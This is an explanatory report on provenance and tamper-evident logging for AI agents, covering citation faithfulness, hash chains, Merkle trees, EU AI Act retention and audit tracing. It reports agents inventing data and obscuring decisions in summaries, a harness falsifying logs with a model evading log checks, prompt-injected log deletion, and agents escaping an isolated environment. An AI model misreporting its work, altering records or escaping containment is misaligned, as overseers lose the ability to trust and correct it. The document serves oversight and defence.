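| The agent summarises its context | A statement relies on text that is missing from the latest prompt | Save the summary as an artifact, with links to the messages it replaced |
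| Several generators work in sequence | The source of one document is another generated document with no record | Carry the original IDs through every step, and mark a missing step "unknown" |

After a person edits an output, software has to determine whether the old link still applies. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links code to the prompts that produced it. When a block is edited, the tool compares the old and new versions and keeps the AI label if their similarity score is above 0.75. In a survey of 24 people, more than 83% agreed with the label in four of five scenarios, though they saw only screenshots. Some thought a choice between "human" and "AI" was too simple.

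A similarity score is also a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Changing £61,400 to £64,100 barely alters the text but makes the figure wrong. Any edit to a number, a comparison or a permission should therefore get its own entry, however small.

A finer method records who wrote each character. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) tracks authorship for each changed byte and then calculates the AI share of each line. If a person changes 5 bytes of a 50-byte generated line, the line is 90% AI-written. This avoids having to label the whole line as either human-written or AI-written, but the share does not show how important the person's edit was.

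Git, the most widely used version-control system, can skip a list of formatting commits when it looks for a line's origin. This works well only if those commits contain only formatting changes. Moved text is harder to trace because Git normally detects renamed files by comparing whole files, which can miss a move of only part of a file. Leith's tracing tool traces these partial moves with a fixed procedure rather than a language model, so that its results are reproducible.

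Squashing commits is common because it keeps a project's main history short. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) notes that squashing also hides how often code changed. If an ordinary merge drops a provenance label, it leaves what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a "confident but incomplete history".

Albu and colleagues store Tracybot's links in notes attached to commits. Amending or rebasing a commit replaces it with a new one, so a script attaches a new note to the replacement. That script may not run when commits are squashed on a hosting company's server. Before relying on such a tool, a team should merge a small labelled change in the usual way and check that its links are still there.

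Losses add up when several generators work in sequence. In the ReqGenX study, GPT-4o's atoms covered 46.2% of one specification, and the notes it made from them covered only 23.5%. Measuring coverage after each step shows where the text was lost, which comparing only the first and last documents cannot show.

### When a model summarises its own log

A full session log can be too long for most people to read, but Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, found a problem with keeping a summary instead. At Idaho National Laboratory, they used Claude Code and Codex to add two test cases to TMAP8, which simulates how tritium moves through materials in fusion energy systems. Their rules required both the raw logs and a human-readable version.

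The AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". The researchers do not say how often this happened or give examples, so the finding is a warning, not a measured error rate. In the same project, the researchers asked an agent to read data points from a published graph. It invented some of them without expressing any doubt, and someone eventually had to extract the data by hand. A summary that read only "extracted the experimental data" would have hidden the fact that some points were invented.

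Bhave and colleagues suggest telling the agent to preserve important prompts and decisions in its summaries, but their agents sometimes overlooked written instructions during long sessions. For anything essential, the researchers recommend a script that automatically copies the raw log into the project before each commit. To save space, they suggest keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Compression that preserves every word is safer, because a simplified log may omit the same decisions that a summary would.

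A link also has to lead to the right part of the log. A whole session may cover many unrelated tasks, while the last prompt before a change may be only "go ahead". Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it, and keeps the full text of prompts and responses. With Claude Code and Codex, it searches back through at most five prompts that changed no files, so a decision made before those would be missing from the group.

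### Available, cited and depended on

A link between a statement and a source can mean three different things:

- **The source was available.** The agent had the file in its context or could open it. The platform's log can show this.
- **The output cites the source.** A reader can see this in the text, and can check whether the source supports the statement.
- **The output depended on the source.** With a different source, or without it, the output would have been different. Neither the log nor the citation can show this.

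Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that source. A model may produce an answer from its training and then cite whichever passage matches. They call this post-rationalisation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a small edit to a document can change which source a model cites. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

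With the researchers' baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this happened to 9.1–14.8% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and to 2.9% in a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the model never cited the altered passage for those statements.

That comparison is essential because a high citation rate can look alarming on its own. In another version of the test, the researchers deliberately chose passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. It cited them 100% of the time without the planted words and 79–90% of the time with them.

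### Removing a source and regenerating

To test whether a statement depends on a source, a reviewer removes that source, leaves everything else unchanged, generates the output again and checks whether the statement still appears. This resembles the removal tests on permissions, in which the reviewer checks whether the agent still completes its task.

Suppose that the January sales report gives wholesale sales as £58,200. The agent had four files that month, including the corrections file. The wholesale team had already entered its correction in the spreadsheet, so two files contain the same total. The reviewer runs the agent 20 times with each set of files:

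| Files available | Reports that give £58,200, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except the online spreadsheet | 20 |
| All except the wholesale spreadsheet | 19 |
| All except the corrections file | 20 |
| Neither the wholesale spreadsheet nor the corrections file | 0 |

The agent needed either the wholesale spreadsheet or the corrections file to produce the figure. Removing both together reveals this, whereas removing one file at a time makes the figure appear to depend on none of the files.

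Researchers often measure the same effect with probabilities, without generating new text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for a source *c* and an output *Y*:

score = ln p(Y | all sources) − ln p(Y | all sources except c)

If removing a source cuts the probability of a sentence from 0.80 to 0.02, the score is ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. If a second source contains the same fact, the probability may fall only to 0.76, for a score of about 0.05. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes how to estimate such effects with provable guarantees if the model meets a condition called stability. Many hosted models do not provide these probabilities, so their users have to regenerate the output.

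### Changing a value instead

A removal test cannot show which of two matching files the agent used. The reviewer can find out more by changing the total in a copy of the wholesale spreadsheet to £58,700 and leaving the corrections file unchanged. If most new reports give £58,700, the agent normally takes the figure from the spreadsheet.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used this method to detect answers that come from a model's training. The researchers replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original value had relied on its training.

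Across six models, 1.2–15.7% of the testable statements came from the model's memory rather than the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the statements from memory, about as often as to statements from the passages.

The result depends on how the reviewer makes the change. For one model, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The researchers' first attempt also left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Some models also flag the change. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false value but added that the source seemed wrong.

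Both kinds of test show how the agent behaves in new runs, so they cannot prove what happened in the original run, especially if the vendor has since updated the model. They also take time. The January example needed 100 runs to check a single figure, so most teams will want to test only the most important statements.

### Why the model's explanation does not settle it

When an agent explains where it got a figure, the explanation is also generated text, and the model can match a plausible source to the answer just as it can with a citation. In Leith's project, 89.3% of Claude's statements about the root cause of a problem were accurate, and about one in four or five of its responses contained at least one error. Those figures come from a single project, but they are a good reason to check an explanation. Asking the agent is still much less work than removing sources, and its answer can suggest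 which one to remove first.

An automatic check that the cited passage supports a statement does not establish that the model used the passage either. Abbas and colleagues found that such checkers did no better than chance at separating answers based on memory from answers based on the passages. The best of the ten methods they compared measured how much the sources changed the model's probabilities for the disputed value, but more than half of the statements it flagged were false alarms.

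The main difficulty is that a model may be able to produce a fact without the source and still take it from the source. One model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when the passages contained a false value, it followed them in 191 of those cases. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal state with and without the source, looking for signs of whether it recalled a fact or took it from the source. Their results are promising but partial, and customers of a hosted model usually can't access its internal state.

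For each important statement, the provenance record should have separate fields for the sources available, the sources cited and the result of any dependence test. The test result should include the number of runs and the model version. If nobody has run a test, the field should contain "not tested", so that a later reader does not mistake a citation for evidence of dependence.

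## Protecting the records against alteration and loss

A field that contains "not tested" is no help if the agent can later change it to "passed". Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record since its author stored it, but not that the record was true or covers everything the agent did.

### Who writes the record

If an agent can edit its own log, the log is not reliable evidence of what the agent did. The original sales report agent had a shell and could write anywhere in its folder, so it could have changed any log kept there. It might have deleted the lines about an email while following instructions in a malicious document, or while tidying up.

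The records should come from the software that runs the agent, called the harness. It calls the model, runs the tools that the model chooses and returns the results. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness write each record at the moment content moves between the model, its memory and the outside world, and add it to a store that the agent cannot modify. That store needs a login that neither the agent nor its subagents have. Write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date, gives further protection. A second copy under a different administrator protects against loss.

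These measures restrain the agent but not the harness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, altered a coding harness so that it falsified its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness also kept a hash chain, which is meant to expose tampering, but the chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had stored false text from the start.

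Ordinary design choices can have a similar effect. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records were missing tool calls but looked complete. The researchers also had a language model examine the code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

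Careful reading is a weak safeguard against altered records. In one study, researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records, and a human panel noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched originals.

Dai and colleagues had much better results with a second log outside the harness. It captures all traffic between the harness and the model, every program that starts, and every file that changes. Software then checks each log against the other to find events missing from the harness's record and entries that were invented or altered. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

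A model that knew the rules still got past the check in all 35 attempts by reusing genuine sentences from the same record. A stricter version of the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the results may not hold for agents that work for days.

Most companies already have some outside records. A mail gateway logs deliveries, a file store logs who opened what, and some model vendors keep copies of each call. In the *Hearsay* test, the vendor's copies of 708 calls matched the outside log exactly. Outside records are most useful when the agent cannot bypass the system that writes them.

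### A hash chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

Here H is the hash function. This is a shortened log of Monday's sales report, with invented hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `wholesale.xlsx` | `0000…` | `a1f3…` |
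| 2 | Calculator call 9 returned 61,400 | `a1f3…` | `7be0…` |
| 3 | Wrote `weekly-report.docx` | `7be0…` | `c592…` |

To check the log, a program recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one. These changes break the chain:

| Change | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edit 61,400 to 64,100 in entry 2 | The content of entry 2 no longer gives `7be0…` |
| Make the same edit and recalculate the hash of entry 2 | Entry 3 still refers to `7be0…`, which no longer exists |
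| Delete entry 2 | Entry 3 refers to `7be0…`, but the entry before it has `a1f3…` |
| Swap entries 2 and 3 | Each now follows an entry whose hash it does not contain |

Numbering the entries also helps. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service for agents that puts a sequence number in every row. The service's checker reports the first break and whether the cause is a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or altered content.

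### What the chain misses

If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. The chain also stays valid if someone edits entry 2 and then recalculates every hash from there on. An operator could also keep two versions that share entry 1 and then diverge, showing 61,400 to an auditor and 64,100 to a customer. Both versions would pass the check.

Digital signatures prevent some of this tampering. The logging service signs each entry with a private key, and the matching public key lets others check signatures but not create them. An intruder who edits the log without the private key can recalculate the chain but cannot produce valid signatures for the altered entries. The key must therefore be kept out of the agent's reach. A keyed hash gives similar protection with one shared secret, but everyone who can check the entries can also forge them.

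Signatures do not reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of a log, because the remaining entries are still valid. They also do not stop the key's owner from signing two different histories. An outside witness therefore needs to keep a record of the log's earlier states. For example, the logging service could send the witness its latest hash and the number of entries every hour. If the witness received a count of 412 at 08:00 and the log now has 409 entries, some are missing. If two customers compare the hashes they received for entry 412 and find that they differ, the operator has kept two versions of the log.

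The witness that holds the log's hashes should be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. An auditor, a customer or a timestamping service could serve as the witness. An intruder can still rewrite entries added since the operator last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often leaves less time for tampering.

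### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To prove that entry 2 belongs to a long chain, the operator may have to supply every later entry up to a hash that the witness holds. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Monday's run had 16 tool calls. The logging service hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get 8 new hashes, then 4, then 2, and finally a single root that depends on every call.

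To prove that calculator call 9 is in the tree, the operator supplies the call's record and four neighbouring hashes, one per level. The checker combines them step by step and compares the result with the root. The other 15 records can stay private.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a tree with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of all the entry hashes would take about 33.6 million bytes.

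A transparency log is an append-only log, usually built on a Merkle tree, that outsiders can inspect. Its operator can prove that an entry is included and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea from early work on linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, which applies it to the certificates that identify websites across the internet. Outsiders still need to compare the root hashes they receive, because an operator could otherwise show different trees to different people.

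A company would normally publish only the root or the hashes of its agent records, as the prompts themselves may be confidential.

### Tests of tamper-evident logs for agents

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) added these protections one at a time and tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events, making each kind of change at ten positions. The last column adds anchoring, which here means storing the root of each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers.

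| Change | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With public anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two diverging copies | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Used alone, the chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry. That entry was one of ten positions tested, so the 90% detection rate is weak evidence of how often real tampering would escape. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the recorder had already stored a root for the batch. An intruder who could also replace that root would defeat the check, unless someone outside held a copy of the original.

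The full system took about 48 microseconds to record each event, and each record used 512 bytes. At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider write-once storage and a hash chain enough for internal audits, and suggest a timestamping service or transparency log for partners who can agree on one. Public anchoring is mainly useful when parties in a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The researchers did not test the alternatives against each other.

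Two other tests show that detection depends on the kind of tampering. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a log with keyed hashes exposed all 500 attempts to alter it. Each log had ten entries, and the deletions removed one from the middle. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the log caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how many entries it should have. A reviewer who tests a logging system should therefore always try removing the last entry.

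AEGIS is a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and records each decision in a signed hash chain. The records include blocked calls and approvals as well as completed actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives them its highest grade for integrity, but the grade applies only to calls that pass through AEGIS, so a reviewer still has to check whether the agent can reach a tool another way.

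### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the record is true or that the log is complete.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. In one version of the case, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. More signatures on the three recorded emails would not show which of these happened.

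Zhao and colleagues also prove that a log written only by the agent and its operators can never confirm such a claim. Suppose the log lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but a check that uses only the log must give the same answer in both. Confirming the claim requires an independent record that would reveal the missing email.

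Disproving the claim takes less evidence, because one unapproved email is enough if the log of approvals is complete. In the same example, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the authorisation server had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation did not meet the firm's policy because it came from the agent's own interface.

For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues classify the result as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault. An auditor who counted the missing approval as a violation could be blaming the agent for a storage error.

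A log can also be intact but incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while records that also covered memory, summaries, rollbacks and handoffs to subagents revealed 98.3%. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Auditors can test for missing entries by sampling known events and looking for them in the log.

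### The IETF draft on agent conversations

Companies that want to exchange these records need a common format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The format covers messages, tool calls and their results, reasoning and system events. It uses existing IETF methods to sign a record and register it with a transparency service.

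The proposal is still an early individual draft and is not an IETF standard. Birkholz and colleagues published version 00 in February 2026 and version 01 on 31 August. They have presented it in DISPATCH, the IETF group that considers where new proposals belong. A related IETF draft would store the records in vCon, a general format for conversations, and use vCon's rules for identity, redaction and signing.

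The February working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) bases its record fields on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents, whose logs differed considerably. Cursor's logs, for example, had no timestamps, session IDs or model names. The conversion software created the missing session IDs and entered "unknown" for the model. A converted record can therefore have a valid signature and still contain an ID that the original agent never used. The signature should come with a note of which fields the converter added.

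The draft's first goal is to assure readers that a record matches the actual conversation, and the presentation promises cryptographic proof of this. A signature alone cannot prove it, as the *Hearsay* test showed. The draft also includes plans for remote attestation, in which a computer gives evidence of the software it is running. This could show that nobody had modified the recorder, but actions that bypass the recorder would still be missing from the record.

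### Why rerunning a prompt is weak verification

Sending the same prompt to the model again is an unreliable way to check a record, because language models usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. If a report has 400 tokens and the model has a 99% chance of repeating each one, the chance of getting an identical report is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but small numerical differences between servers can still change a token and everything after it.

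The model or the agent's sources may have changed since the record was made, and the vendor may have retired the model. Rerunning the agent may therefore give a different answer even if the record is accurate, and a matching answer shows only that the agent can produce that result, perhaps through different steps.

Other steps are much easier to repeat:

| Step | Exactly repeatable? | What the investigator needs |
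|---|---|---|
| Hash the spreadsheets and the report | Yes | The saved files |
| Repeat calculator call 9 | Yes | The 37 values in cells D2 to D38 |
| Compare the grant with the ceiling | Yes | The saved version of each |
| Run tests on generated code | Usually | The same code, packages and settings, with fixed times and random values |
| Feed the saved model responses back into the agent's program | Usually | The same program version and saved tool results |
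| Ask the model for a new response | No | The saved original response |
| Fetch a web page again | No | The saved original page |

Feeding the saved responses back into the program should produce the same tool calls in the same order. If it doesn't, the program may have changed or the record may be incomplete.

Zhao and colleagues describe an exact rerun of a program that applies fixed rules to 1,187 agent configurations and scores how well the rules detect excessive permissions. The rerun kept the version of every software package fixed and made no new model calls, and its output was identical to the byte. Dai and colleagues warn that their agent runs are random, but they released the saved records so that others can repeat the analysis.

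### Secrets, personal data and deletion

Prompts can contain passwords and customer details, neither of which should be stored in a log that nobody can change. Where possible, the harness should add credentials to a tool call after the model has written it, so that they never enter the prompt. Redaction software can remove other credentials before storage, but it will probably miss some. If a password reaches the log, the company should replace it as well as redact the entry.

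The hash should cover the exact text the model received, so redacting any of that text means it no longer matches the hash. One solution is to divide the prompt into parts, hash each part separately and put the list of hashes in the chain. The company can then delete a customer's address but keep its hash, and still check the rest of the prompt. An IETF presentation on vCon similarly proposes removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace.

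The hash that remains must not reveal the deleted text. The system should add a long random value (a salt) to each employee number before hashing it, so that nobody can work out which of 500 numbers the hash matches. The salt belongs in the restricted store with the original text, because an attacker who finds it beside the hash needs at most 500 attempts. Once the company has deleted both the text and the salt, the hash is practically useless for recovering the number.

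Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers. With the same key, an employee number always gives the same result, so an investigator can find related entries without seeing the number. However, others can also link a person's activity this way, and anyone with the key can guess the number. The restricted store should encrypt the full text and log every access. The agent's administrators should not be able to delete that log.

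Encryption also makes later deletion easier. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content and the decisions, while the sensitive text is stored in separate encrypted fields. When the retention period ends, the system clears those fields, keeps the rows and logs the redaction, and the chain still passes its check.

Some systems erase a record by deleting its encryption key instead of its text. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an auditor can read selected events without seeing the others. But the system calculates each event key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret, so a deleted key can be recalculated while the key or secret above it still exists. A company that may have to delete single events would do better to give each one an independent random key and, when deleting an event, to delete its key from backups too.

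Bindschaedler and colleagues write that whether deleting keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still identify someone. A time, a tool name and an employee's hashed number may be enough to identify them. Personal data should never go on a public blockchain, because the company cannot remove it later.

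Records can also be deleted by accident, and a hash cannot restore a lost prompt. The company should keep backups of the text, the keys and the log, and regularly check that it can restore all three together.

### Logging and retention under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring, education and credit, and Annex I covers AI in products already regulated by EU safety law. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that writes a weekly sales report probably would not.

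The Act separates providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their name, from deployers, which use it in their work. A company that uses a generator to build a hiring agent for itself may be both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor its operation |
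| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control on the same terms, again for at least six months |

Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the retention period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

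Article 12 has extra logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The IETF draft's table of legal requirements lists some of these items without noting that they apply only to biometric systems, so the Act is the safer source.

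The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as Zhao and colleagues note.

Article 12 does not require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. A company could therefore comply with it and still be unable to prove to a customer that its logs are unaltered.

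Six months is a minimum and may be too short for an investigation. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available, according to Birkholz and colleagues. Records about an agent's permissions should be kept for at least as long as the agent exists. The reviewer approved the sales agent's grant on 14 September 2026 for six months. If the company deleted every record after six months, it would lose the approval and the reasons for it in March 2027, just when someone has to decide whether to renew the grant. Shah and Kathrotia likewise advise keeping the conversation behind any text saved in an agent's memory for as long as the memory exists.

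## Tracing a faulty output back to its origin

On Tuesday 6 October, the wholesale manager in the invented company objects to Monday's sales report. The report gives wholesale sales as £61,400, but the manager's own figure is £65,200. The reviewer has to find out why the report is £3,800 short. Asking the agent would only produce more generated text, so the reviewer starts with the records.

### Following the wrong figure backwards

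The audit begins with the manager's copy of the report and ends with the person who asked for the agent.

| Record | What the reviewer finds | What would be undecided without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the report | The manager's copy has the hash `9c41…`, so it is the file that Monday's run wrote | Whether somebody changed the figure after the run |
| Link from the passage | The figure is the sum of cells D2 to D38 in `wholesale.xlsx`, from calculator call 9 | Which of 3 spreadsheets and 12 calculations to check |
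| Calculator call | The 37 values do add up to 61,400 | Whether the agent made an arithmetic error |
| File version | The saved copy with hash `e852…` has sales down to row 40; the last two rows are new customers, with £2,300 and £1,500 | Whether those rows were there on Monday or somebody added them later |
| Prompt | Task prompt version 4 tells the agent to add cells D2 to D38 | Whether the agent chose the range itself |
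| Agent definition | The run used version 2, which derives from version 1; the generator wrote version 1 and the first task prompt in the same run | Who or what first wrote the range |
| Grant | The agent could read the whole spreadsheet, with an approval dated 14 September | Whether a permission had hidden the last two rows |
| Generator's run | Generator version 3.2 used reporting template version 7, which tells it to copy cell ranges from a sample file; the sample had 37 customers | Whether this is a single slip or affects other agents |
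| Request | Employee 217 asked for "total wholesale sales" | Whether the employee wanted only the original 37 customers |

The fault lies at the step that produced a wrong output from correct inputs. The agent followed a faulty prompt, and the generator wrote that prompt from a faulty template, so the mistake started with whoever wrote the template. If the reviewer had stopped at the prompt and changed D38 to D40, the report would have been wrong again as soon as another customer joined. The removal tests in September did not catch the error because their spreadsheets also had 37 customers.

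The records show that the prompt contained the range and that the agent used it, but not that the prompt caused the agent to use it. To check, the reviewer changes the instruction to "add every row that has a customer name" and runs the agent 20 times on the saved spreadsheet. All 20 reports give £65,200.

Some missing records would only slow the audit. Without the link from the passage, the reviewer could still repeat all 12 calculations and look for the one that gives 61,400. Losing Monday's version of the spreadsheet would be worse, because the reviewer could not recover its rows from the hash.

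### From a corrupt file to everything that used it

The next day, the finance team discovers that the online shop's export has counted refunds as sales since 21 September. Three weekly versions of `online.xlsx` are therefore wrong, and the reviewer has to find everything that used them:

1. Make a list of the three corrupt versions' hashes.
2. Find every artifact whose record names a listed hash among its inputs, and add that artifact's hash to the list.
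3. Repeat step 2 with the new hashes until a round adds nothing.

| Round | Artifacts found | How the error could have reached them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weekly sales reports and a stock forecast | Each used a corrupt version of the spreadsheet |
| 2 | The September board slides and a list of goods to order | The slides used two of the weekly reports, and the order list used the forecast |
| 3 | A pricing agent | The generator took its sales target from the board slides |
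| 4 | 26 price changes | The pricing agent made them |
| 5 | None | |

The pricing agent is an artifact too, so everything it produces belongs on the list. A search that followed only data files would miss the 26 price changes, which customers can already see. The reviewer should deal with these changes and the order list first, because they have effects outside the company.

The search finds artifacts that might be wrong. The stock forecast may have used only the quantities in the spreadsheet and ignored the sales figures, so someone has to check whether the corrupt cells affected it. The search can also miss artifacts. A copy of the spreadsheet saved in another format has a different hash, so the search won't find it unless a record connects the two. The same happens when someone types a figure into an email or when later edits break a link.

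Provenance records link an output to its inputs. To search from an input to its outputs, the company needs an index of the records that contain each input hash. Otherwise a program has to read every record in every round.

### Who granted the access, and who else has it

If the mail gateway shows that version 1 of the sales agent sent a customer price list to an outside address on 9 September, an investigator can use the same records to find out why that version had a mail tool.

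The record for version 1 lists reporting template version 7 as the source of the mail tool. Neither the employee's request nor any document the generator read mentions email, so the generator granted access to it because of the template.

To check whether anyone approved version 1's grant, the reviewer searches the approvals for its hash and finds no match. The approval of 14 September covers only the grant with hash `52d7…`, which has no mail tool. Even an approval of the right grant on that date would not have authorised an email sent five days earlier, so the reviewer has to compare times as well as hashes.

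The reviewer then lists every other agent that generator version 3.2 produced. There are 14, and nine of them have a mail tool. All nine came from reporting template version 7, while the other five came from other templates, which supports the conclusion that the template is at fault. This search has to compare the full grants, not just the definition files, and should also cover any subagents the nine agents created. All nine then need a new permission review.

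### When several agents share an account

Suppose instead that the nine reporting agents all log in to the file store as `reports-service`. The file store's log shows that this account opened a payroll file at 07:01:12 on Monday. According to the platform, four of the agents were running at that moment, each for a different employee.

If one agent's tool log contains the call that opened the payroll file, the reviewer can match it to the file's access record. But if the agent used a shell or a subagent that left no record, the reviewer can't tell from the access time alone which of the four agents opened the file. The reviewer then doesn't know who made the request or whether that person had a right to see the payroll data.

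Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, which sells data-access software, describes the same gap in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. If a log shows only that a service account opened sensitive data, the security team cannot tell from it who authorised the access or why.

A shared account can also give people access they should not have. An article in The Hacker News that promotes another vendor's product describes a new employee with deliberately limited permissions who asks a marketing agent to analyse why customers leave. The agent has broad access so it can serve many roles, and it returns details about specific customers that the employee could not open directly. The query looks normal because the log attributes it to the agent.

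Giving each agent its own account identifies the agent, but not the user it is acting for. A token that names both can give the service this information. Where a service does not support such tokens, the platform can attach the run's ID to every request, provided that the service logs the ID and the agent cannot change it. For scheduled runs, the record should name a current owner, because the employee who set up the schedule may have left the company.

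### Testing the trail before it is needed

To test whether the records can be used to trace an output to its source, one person adds an invented customer to a test copy of the wholesale spreadsheet, runs the copy through the usual agents and keeps a private list of everything that results. The test needs its own folder and mailbox so that the false figures do not reach a real report.

A second person, who can't see the list, then tries to trace one of the final outputs back to the spreadsheet and the request. Next, they receive the spreadsheet's hash and try to find every artifact that used it. If they find 7 of 8 and the missing one is a PDF copy, the company knows it has to record file conversions.

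The second person should not search for the invented customer's name, because a real error has no such label. Afterwards, the first person can search all the test output for the name, which may turn up copies missing from both the list and the records. The test should also include harder routes, such as a subagent, a merge or a person's edit.

OpenAI plans related tests for its research systems. It is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that check whether its controls still work. These test whether anyone would notice a problem, not whether they could trace it.

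A company can also replay a past incident to test new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed a recording of its July incident with new monitoring switched on. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the monitoring may do less well on a new one. A team can test its records in a similar way by giving a solved case to someone who doesn't know the answer.

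### What 59 clean samples show

Planted sources test only a few chosen routes. The reviewer can estimate how often chains are incomplete by trying to trace a random sample of real artifacts back to their requests. A chain passes if every link exists and every hash leads to a stored file.

Let *p* be the share of all artifacts with a broken chain. The chance that *n* random artifacts all pass is:

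(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, this is 0.95ⁿ, and if *p* is higher, the chance is lower still. For 95% confidence, the reviewer needs a sample large enough that a clean result would happen at most 5% of the time when *p* is 5% or more:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The smallest whole number is 59. With 59 samples the chance is 4.85%, while with 58 it is 5.10%, which is just too high.

The 95% confidence describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this company's failure rate is below 5%. That probability also depends on how likely the different rates were before the test.

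The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The sample is random and comes from a complete list.** The list should come from the file store, the mail gateway and similar systems, because a list taken from the provenance records would leave out every artifact that has none.
- **The samples are independent.** If the reviewer picks one run and checks all ten files it wrote, that may amount to little more than one check.
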